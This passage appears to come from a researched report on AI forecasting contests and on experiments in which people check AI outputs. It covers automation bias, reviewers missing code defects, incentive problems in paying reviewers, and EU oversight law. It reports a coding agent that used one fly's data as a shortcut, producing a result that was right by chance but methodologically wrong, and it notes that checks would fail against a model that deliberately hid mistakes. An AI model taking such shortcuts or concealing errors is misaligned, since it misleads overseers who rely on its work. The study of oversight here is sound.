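| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, estimated from the p-value |

The bots made no clear progress against the Pros for the first four seasons, then nearly closed the gap. When Good Judgment responded to the July announcement, it could still cite Metaculus's earlier finding that the Pros led by a large margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the latest difference, which means that if the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least this size would appear more than 90% of the time. The interval for the difference still includes a modest lead for either team.

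These results are the best response to the complaint about ForecastBench's old human baseline, because a different test, in which people and bots answered the same questions, also found near-parity. They also partly address the complaint about yes-or-no questions. In spring, the bot team trailed on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice (−5.02) questions but led on numerical ones (3.47). Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures, since there were only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions.

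The best individual forecasters were still human. In summer, four of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, down from nine in spring. The teams could still nearly tie because combining forecasts cancels some of the bots' separate mistakes. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while ten bots combined scored −1.25. Including weak bots can undo this benefit, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

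The individual rankings also depend on how many questions each forecaster answered, because they are based on total points rather than average points. In spring, one bot had a higher average than six of the ten Pros but finished fifteenth, having answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average might have been lower on the full set. A bot that skips questions is less useful to a buyer who needs them all answered, but its low rank is not good evidence that it forecasts badly.

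### The AI that won the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, mainly for people, in which bots can take part but not win prizes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says it has about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and military strikes. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. That summer an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

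An AI can win the Cup in the same season that four Pros beat every bot in FutureEval. The two contests use different questions and have different human entrants, and a Cup winner only has to beat the people who enter. First place also depends heavily on luck. If a contest has 20 equally skilled front-runners and five are bots, a bot will win a quarter of the time. FutureEval's team score depends less on one lucky entrant because it combines ten forecasters on each side.

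de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares Cup results to exhibition matches. Bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, shortly before the end of the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

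Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) states that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal it, but the evidence that they beat it is thinner and consists mainly of one Cup and a narrow lead on ForecastBench's market questions.

The AI systems may have reached this level in a different way from people. De Neufville believes that human forecasters often use judgement in place of research that would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For the Cup, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Such research lets an AI system base more of its forecast on past frequencies and less on impressions. De Neufville also lists weaknesses of AI forecasters, some of which people share: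 they sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss a connection, and they cannot read every web page.

Developers also copy methods from good human forecasters. Metaculus gives its own bots a news summary and tells them to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no. It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. These simple bots did well in earlier tournaments, and one finished first in early 2025. In spring 2026, none of them reached the top ten, so a strong model with basic instructions was no longer enough to match the best specialised systems.

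### Forecasts that the contests do not score

The contests mostly ask what will happen, but governments and companies often want to know what will happen if they take a certain action. Such questions call for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another occurs. Alexander reports that, about a year before November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts whom Alexander consulted thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better test.

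Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Suppose the economy is weak before half of all elections. The opposition wins 80% of those elections and 30% of the others. Whoever wins, the economy has a 70% chance of being bad the next year if it was weak before the election and a 20% chance if it was not. A perfect forecaster would give a 56% chance of a bad economy if the opposition wins and 31% if it loses, although the result does not affect the economy.

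Separate forecasts for weak and strong economies would reveal this, because within each group the chance is the same whoever wins. An AI system could consider many such factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people to work through. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study that tests how well it works. The method can give the wrong answer if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

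Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built ForecastBench-Sim from Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop civilisations. A forecaster reads a report on the state of a game and predicts what will happen later. To check a causal forecast, the researchers continue the game from the same point with and without a particular change and compare the results, which they couldn't do with an election. They can also produce enough unusual events to score forecasts of them. Success in the game would show that a system can distinguish a cause from a correlation when it has a full report on a simple world, but real policies involve many facts that nobody has recorded.

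Forecasts of rare events are hard to test because a proportionally large mistake in the probability barely affects the Brier score. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and a forecast of 3% has an expected score of 0.0103. An insurer who relied on the second forecast would expect three times as many claims, but a contest would need many questions to detect the difference.

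Forecasts of distant events take years to check. ForecastBench includes questions that resolve up to ten years ahead, but most of the questions it has scored so far are about the near future. By the time the long-range questions resolve, the AI systems that answered them will be obsolete. Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks can expose some faults in long-range forecasts before then, but they cannot show that a forecast is accurate.

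People and AI also make the same mistake on some subjects. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. This case proves little by itself, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. On such questions, an AI system could match the best human forecasters and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

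In all these contests, forecasters are given the questions, and no contest measures skill at writing them. That skill matters because an accurate probability is of little use to a minister if it answers the wrong question. Good Judgment says that when it asked language models to write forecasting questions on complex topics, they assumed data existed when it did not, left it unclear what would count as a yes, and missed the political context that would make the answer useful. The company describes only its own trials, and it also sells question writing as a service.

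A minister also needs to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. Harford argues that people learn this partly by making forecasts themselves, just as students learn things from writing an essay that they would not learn from reading one. De Neufville is more hopeful, because an AI system can answer follow-up questions and explore alternatives much faster than a panel of experts. The contests score the final probability and not the explanation, so a system could rank first and still give poor reasons for its forecasts.

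## Experiments on people checking AI judgements

Someone who receives a forecast or a diagnosis from an AI system has to decide whether to accept it. An overseer is a person whose job is to catch the system's mistakes. Unlike researchers who score forecasts, an overseer usually has to decide before the outcome is known, using the AI's answer, any reasons that come with it, and their own knowledge.

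An AI system can present reasoning that its overseer is unable to check. The reasoning may be too hard, such as a physics solution given to someone who last studied physics at school. It may be too long, such as a hundred pages of working to read in one morning. Or it may contain unfamiliar kinds of errors, so that an experienced checker looks in the wrong places.

People also let through mistakes they could easily have caught, because they tend to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. This tendency is called automation bias. So when people miss an AI's errors in an experiment, that is evidence of overfacing only if they tried to check and could not.

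### Combining the AI's view with one's own

An overseer with some evidence of their own needs to know how far the AI's opinion should change their mind. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease, so the odds that a given patient has it are 1 to 9. An AI system flags the scans of 90% of the patients who have the disease and 10% of those who do not. A flag is nine times likelier if the patient is ill, so it multiplies the odds by nine:

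odds after the flag = (1 ÷ 9) × 9 = 1, or a probability of 50%

The doctor then orders a blood test that is as informative as the flag and independent of it, meaning that its errors have nothing to do with the AI's errors. A positive result multiplies the odds by nine again:

odds after the flag and the test = (1 ÷ 9) × 9 × 9 = 9, or a probability of 90%

If the doctor instead looks at the scan and sees the same shadow that the AI reacted to, this adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 50%.

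| Evidence | Correct probability | If the doctor ignores the base rate | If the doctor treats all evidence as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's flag | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| The flag and an independent blood test | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| The flag and the same shadow, seen again | 50% | 90% | 90% |

A doctor who takes the flag alone to mean a 90% chance of disease has neglected the base rate. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that many cases of over-reliance on AI are this familiar mistake. In this example, the doctor could arrive at 90% either by assuming at the start that illness and health are equally likely, or by confusing the share of ill patients that the system flags with the chance that a flagged patient is ill.

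Mikhaylova and colleagues also criticise the common advice that people should accept an AI's suggestions about as often as the AI is right. Suppose a system is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and an overseer accepts 80% of its answers without knowing which ones are correct. The overseer will be right on only 68% of the questions, because most of the answers they reject were correct. To do better than the system, they have to know which answers to reject.

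The proposed remedy is a screen that first asks for the overseer's estimate, then shows the AI's suggestion and its reliability, and then calculates the combined probability. The result depends on how accurate the starting estimate is, so the screen would help most where hospitals or courts keep good records of how common each outcome is.

In *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data on forensic decisions and found signs that people over-rely on AI in particular cases rather than as a fixed habit. They also suggest that making an AI more accurate could worsen over-reliance. That would require people to pay less attention to other evidence as the AI improved, because the same mistake produces a smaller error with a more accurate system. If the hospital's system flagged 99% of ill patients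 and 1% of healthy ones, the correct probability of illness after a flag would be about 92%. An overseer who answered 99% would be 7 points too high, compared with 40 points for the weaker system.

A doctor who answers 90% after seeing the same shadow again has made a different mistake, called correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. In practice the overlap is usually partial, because a doctor and an AI system can misread a scan in different ways. A second look therefore adds some evidence, and the right answer lies between 50% and 90%.

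*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how correlation neglect affects decisions. Extra information cannot hurt a perfect reasoner, who is free to ignore it, but it can hurt someone who counts it twice. When a person and an AI system know mostly different things, even a person who neglects the overlap benefits from the AI's opinion. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong one improves them. When the overlap is large, the best decisions come from either the person alone or the AI alone, never from a person who has seen the AI's opinion. These results follow from the assumption that people ignore the overlap completely, so their value depends on how people actually behave.

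### Radiologists and fact-checkers who made too little use of AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treat an AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, and give the AI's predictions too little weight. On average, seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, but contextual information that the AI lacked did help.

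In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring said that the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was confident, especially that a patient did not have a condition, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

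Double-counting can explain why uncertain predictions caused the harm. In the hospital example, the AI's flag leaves the probability of disease at 50%, which is as uncertain as a prediction can be. A radiologist who counts the shadow again raises it to 90% and may order treatment. If the scan had been equally strong evidence against the disease, the probability would have been about 1%, and counting the scan twice would have made it about 0.1%. The radiologist would have sent the patient home at either probability.

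Moehring and other colleagues also studied fact-checkers, who saw an AI system's probability that a statement was true. When the system was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the system would have done alone, and they sometimes overruled it even when it gave a probability of 95%. The main cause was the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, whereas for the radiologists it was a tendency to treat the AI as less accurate than it was.

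Base-rate neglect cannot be a general account of how people use AI, since these professionals relied too much on their own judgement. Nor was the task too much for them, because the systems gave a number with no reasoning to follow, and using it well required only trusting it in proportion to the system's record.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to send each case to a person alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI advice. Moehring suggested to Krass that developers could instead train AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. For example, a system that read only the blood test would give the doctor independent evidence.

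### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Overseers of language models often have time to look things up when checking for errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that online research made people more confident in an AI's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a probability for each, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI tools, before giving their final probabilities. Recchia and colleagues told them that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

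Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. The list did not help, as participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without it 74%. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be useful.

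Research should have lowered participants' confidence in the AI's wrong answers, because evidence about a false claim should on average count against it, even if some of it is misleading. Participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not blindly accepting everything. But they still moved towards the wrong answers, despite a bonus of $15 for each correct answer.

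Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's explanation. One question asked for the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained the opening words, which were the same in both options, and then the one word that differed. Someone who looks up the opening words will find that GPT-4 translated them correctly, but this doesn't help them choose between the options.

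Correlation neglect is another possible explanation. GPT-4 learned from text on the web, so a person who checks its answer online may find the source of its mistake and take this as independent support. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. If they got the same questions wrong as GPT-4, misleading web pages are the likelier cause of the checkers' errors; otherwise, the cause was probably seeing GPT-4's answer first.

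These ten people's scores varied much more than those of the people who saw the AI's answers. Two got 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, and two others got 50% and 58%. Because the group is so small, this only weakly suggests that seeing the AI's answers moves everyone's score closer to the AI's, including the scores of people who would have done better alone.

### An earlier success and its likely cause

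Earlier research was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They thought participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer conversations about factual questions were associated with worse results. Participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The reanalysis suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

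A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and can tell which ones they are, while the model is right 70% of the time, both on those questions and on the others. Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, which is when oversight would be hardest and most valuable.

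The link between long conversations and wrong answers does not prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions could lead to both more messages and more mistakes. On questions about a long reading passage, where people working with the model also did better than people or the model alone, the length of the conversation made no difference. The reanalysis therefore weakens the case that people had learned to detect the model's errors, but it does not explain all of the original success.

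### Programmers who ran the wrong checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did while checking an AI's work, which makes it easier to see why they failed. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the tests did not detect.

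Participants could not tell from a passed test whether the code had a silent defect, because correct code and silently defective code both passed. The researchers had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it.

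Very few of these failures came from doing nothing. One task asked for a program that adds up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

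| Stage of checking | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at a specific requirement of the task | 40 |
| A result that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 |
| A successful repair | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects without going through these stages.

In six tasks, people relied on the required tests alone, which is the plainest form of automation bias. In another 23, they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. Asking the agent is risky because it may overlook refunds again for the same reason it did the first time. Other failures look more like overfacing. In five tasks, participants tested for the wrong problem, and in another five they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not understand it. Skill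 also mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had really performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

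A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger study. The defects also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of them in one task and 75% in another, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often programmers miss defects in other work.

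### Teachers and the AI label

People can miss errors even when checking is very easy. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a version with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh. Others saw a version with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

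When a grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points for teachers who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the average error was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance.

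The AI label affected harsh grades, but it explains only a small part of the teachers' error, because most of the error was also there when they thought a colleague had given the grade. A school that replaced its AI grader with a second teacher would therefore still have most of the problem. A proposed grade of 5 seems to have worked as an anchor, much like the number on the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

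Goulas and colleagues think teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the system as competent and responsible for its decisions. This explanation has less support than the main result. Teachers answered the questions about competence after they had chosen a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when its grade was harsh, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they deferred to its ability.

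The effect of the label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain. Even so, the results give schools no reason to assume that the teachers who are keenest to use AI will be the best at checking its judgements.

The list made the fair grade easy to work out, so the experiment measured willingness to correct a mistake rather than the ability to find one. Real grading is more ambiguous, which could make teachers rely on the AI more or think harder for themselves.

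### Whether written reasoning helps the checker

An AI system's written reasoning could make an answer easier to check by showing where it came from, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had laid out in six formats. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. GPT-5 had solved all of them correctly, and the researchers added a single mistake to some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

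| How GPT-5 laid out its reasoning | Found the step with the error | Saw an error in correct reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Steps from the most common of several answers | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| An answer with no extended working | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then the steps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
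| A general template, then its use on the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps worked best. The most popular format was a plan followed by steps, but people found little more than half of the errors with it. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors. They found most of the errors in that format, but also raised the most false alarms.

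These percentages come from at most 50 judgements per format, divided between correct and flawed solutions, because each participant looked for errors in only one solution per format. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three false alarms. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in finding errors is much harder to attribute to chance, although the formats also differed in wording and detail.

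The experiment shows that people can check short reasoning about problems they understand. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and the mistakes were ones that people also make. In the four-button game, gpt-oss-20b wrote thousands of tokens before each press. *ReTrace* (2025) tested a tool that turns long reasoning into an interactive diagram. The 18 participants understood the reasoning better with the diagram than with the raw text, and found the work less demanding. But the format that people liked most in the experiment by Lim and colleagues was among the worst for finding errors, so displays that are easier to use still need to be tested for whether they help people catch more mistakes.

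Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the closest test of how people judge reasoning that is too hard for them, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, together with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers. The shares of wrong answers accepted are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

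| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People who saw only the answer did little better than guessing, so the problems were too hard for them. None of the explanations made much difference, and even the best groups misjudged about two in five answers.

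Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that the model's reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the arguments for and against help them tell the difference. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, so it seems to have carried some information about which answers were right. People who saw it were right as often as those who saw the arguments for and against. The people who saw those arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but with about 100 wrong answers judged in each group, a drop from 53% to 47% could be due to chance.

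An experiment by Recchia and colleagues gives some independent support for showing both sides. They let 192 people question an older model, GPT-3.5, about four problems each, one of which it had got wrong. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group was right more often about the problems the model had got wrong, but its overall accuracy of 73% was not clearly better than the other group's 69%. Participants who always accepted the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

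Some participants caught the model's errors by getting it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this will not work on a model whose false claims are consistent with each other. It would also fail on a model that hid its mistakes on purpose. Methods that rely on an AI making careless mistakes may therefore stop working as AI improves.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's verdict trusted it more and noticed fewer of the flaws in its reasoning. People whose own opinion is independent and well informed have good reason to trust a verdict they agree with, but their agreement is not evidence that the AI's reasoning is sound.

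Researchers know least about how well people catch errors they would not think to look for. The grading and reasoning-format experiments used errors that humans ordinarily make. A direct test would give the same people equally serious errors of both kinds, in reasoning of the same length and difficulty, and compare how many of each they found.

### Sending people only the cases where they can help

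If people and AI make different mistakes, an overseer does not need to check everything. People would only need to answer the questions that the AI gets wrong and they get right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked for such questions among 1,886 that covered knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception detection. GPT-5 Mini and more than 420 people answered them.

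On a test set that excluded one group of questions that were very easy for the AI, the AI was right on 68.9% of questions and people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the majority right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have scored 77.8%. The researchers' method, which chose according to how confident each side was, scored 69.3%. It improved so little on the AI alone because the AI's confidence was about the same when it was wrong as when it was right.

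The researchers then tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. On questions the AI got wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

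Another method split each question into parts and asked people about the parts where the AI was unsure. This helped with searching for facts, reading long passages and very hard academic questions, where the parts could be answered separately. It failed on all three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues think it failed because the AI split up the subject of the conversation, so people answered questions about the content and never considered whether one of the speakers was lying.

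## Oversight in working organisations and the limits of review

In most experiments on checking, the researchers knew the right answers and gave participants time to look for mistakes. At work, nobody tells an overseer whether there is a mistake to find, and checking competes for time with the rest of the job.

### Biologists checking AI agents

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report on fieldwork for Data & Society, an American research institute. They followed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents. The main text does not give the number of participants, and all its detailed cases come from that laboratory.

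In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly's data to stand for the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the team at first counted the task as a success. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer.

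Reviewing the steps worked here, but it can take far longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

A well-chosen display can save much of that time. For a task about how flies walk, Ryo looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines rise and fall together, a reviewer can see at a glance that something is wrong. Ryo also worried about a smaller error that would leave the graph looking plausible. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

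Passi and Singh present the graph as an example of real-time monitoring, but the team ran its agents under fixed conditions and examined the results afterwards rather than watching them continuously. The study is therefore more relevant to reviewing finished work than to supervising an agent while it acts.

The team also debated how much to tell an agent in advance. With sparse instructions, it could make wrong assumptions, but detailed instructions could contain so much of the scientific thinking that its success meant little. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions. Running it with detailed instructions cost more, which Ryo had not expected.

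Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to understand a system, see what it is doing and have control over it before they can usefully step in. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. The cases show how errors escape notice, but not how often. They also involved specialists whose job was to test agents, and someone using an agent to meet a deadline would probably check less.

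### Why watchfulness becomes more expensive

Two professors at the Wharton business school, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, have modelled what happens when a company pays people to check an AI system that rarely fails. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one, and the reasoning is easiest to follow in the general form.

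The company can't see how carefully a reviewer checks, so it pays a reward for each final answer that turns out to be right. The AI is wrong with probability p. A lazy reviewer submits the AI's answer unchanged and still earns the reward most of the time. A careful reviewer catches a share q of the AI's errors, which raises the chance of a reward by p × q. If checking costs the reviewer effort worth c, it pays only when:

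reward × p × q ≥ c, or reward ≥ c ÷ (p × q)

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches 90% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the company $500.

| AI error rate | Average loss that one check prevents | Cost of the reviewer's effort | Reward needed for each right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45 | $1 | $11 |
| 1% | $4.50 | $1 | $111 |
| 0.1% | $0.45 | $1 | $1,111 |

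The paradox appears in the middle row. A check prevents $4.50 of losses for $1 of effort, so the company and the reviewer could both gain from it. But the company would have to pay $111 for nearly every task, because nearly every answer is right with or without a check. It would lose less money without checks. In the bottom row, checking would not be worth its cost even if the company could see the reviewer's effort.

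Yin and colleagues prove that the problem affects every payment rule based only on whether final answers are right. For simple rules like this one, the cost grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. For more elaborate rules, they prove only that it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples, so a more elaborate rule might slow the increase considerably.

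The company could pay reviewers only for the AI errors they correct. In the middle row, a bounty of $111 would cost about $1 per task on average, but a careful reviewer would typically go through 111 tasks between payments. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the reviewer earns about $22 for each one caught, checking is worth the effort however accurate the AI is, and the bonuses still average $1 per task. The planted errors must look like the AI's real ones, or reviewers may learn to recognise them and ignore everything else.

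According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, companies facing this problem may delay using better AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The summary recommends AI with predictable weaknesses, so people can concentrate on cases where it is likely to fail. It also states that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive, but this is an untested assumption of the model. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, very few missed defects came from a failure to check at all, so pay is not the only thing that makes people try.

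### Whether reviewing wears away skill

People may also become worse at checking work that they no longer do. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents has this effect. Much of the evidence it cites concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who check an AI's work.

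The most discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy. Experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets out the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study covered only 19 doctors. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The doctors were also still performing the examinations themselves, so the study provides little evidence about people who only review.

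In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer said they had become less able to make plans by hand and to check them. One physicist always checked the AI but would "sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree". This shows a loss of confidence, but showing a loss of skill would require testing staff without the AI.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that better AI makes skills harder to preserve. People in the model learn from cases where the AI fails and forget when they leave cases to it. To keep their skill constant, they must work actively on this share of cases:

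share = forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget. If the AI fails on 10% of cases, people must work on half of all cases. If the AI fails on 1%, people must work on 91%, which leaves little for the AI to do.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that checking a correct answer teaches nothing. If it teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the two shares become 15% and 17%. The required share still rises as the AI improves, but too little to matter. Choosing between these assumptions requires data that the model does not provide, so the loss of skill among reviewers remains a plausible conjecture. An employer could test for it by having reviewers do some cases without AI, which would also give them practice.

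### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
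- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

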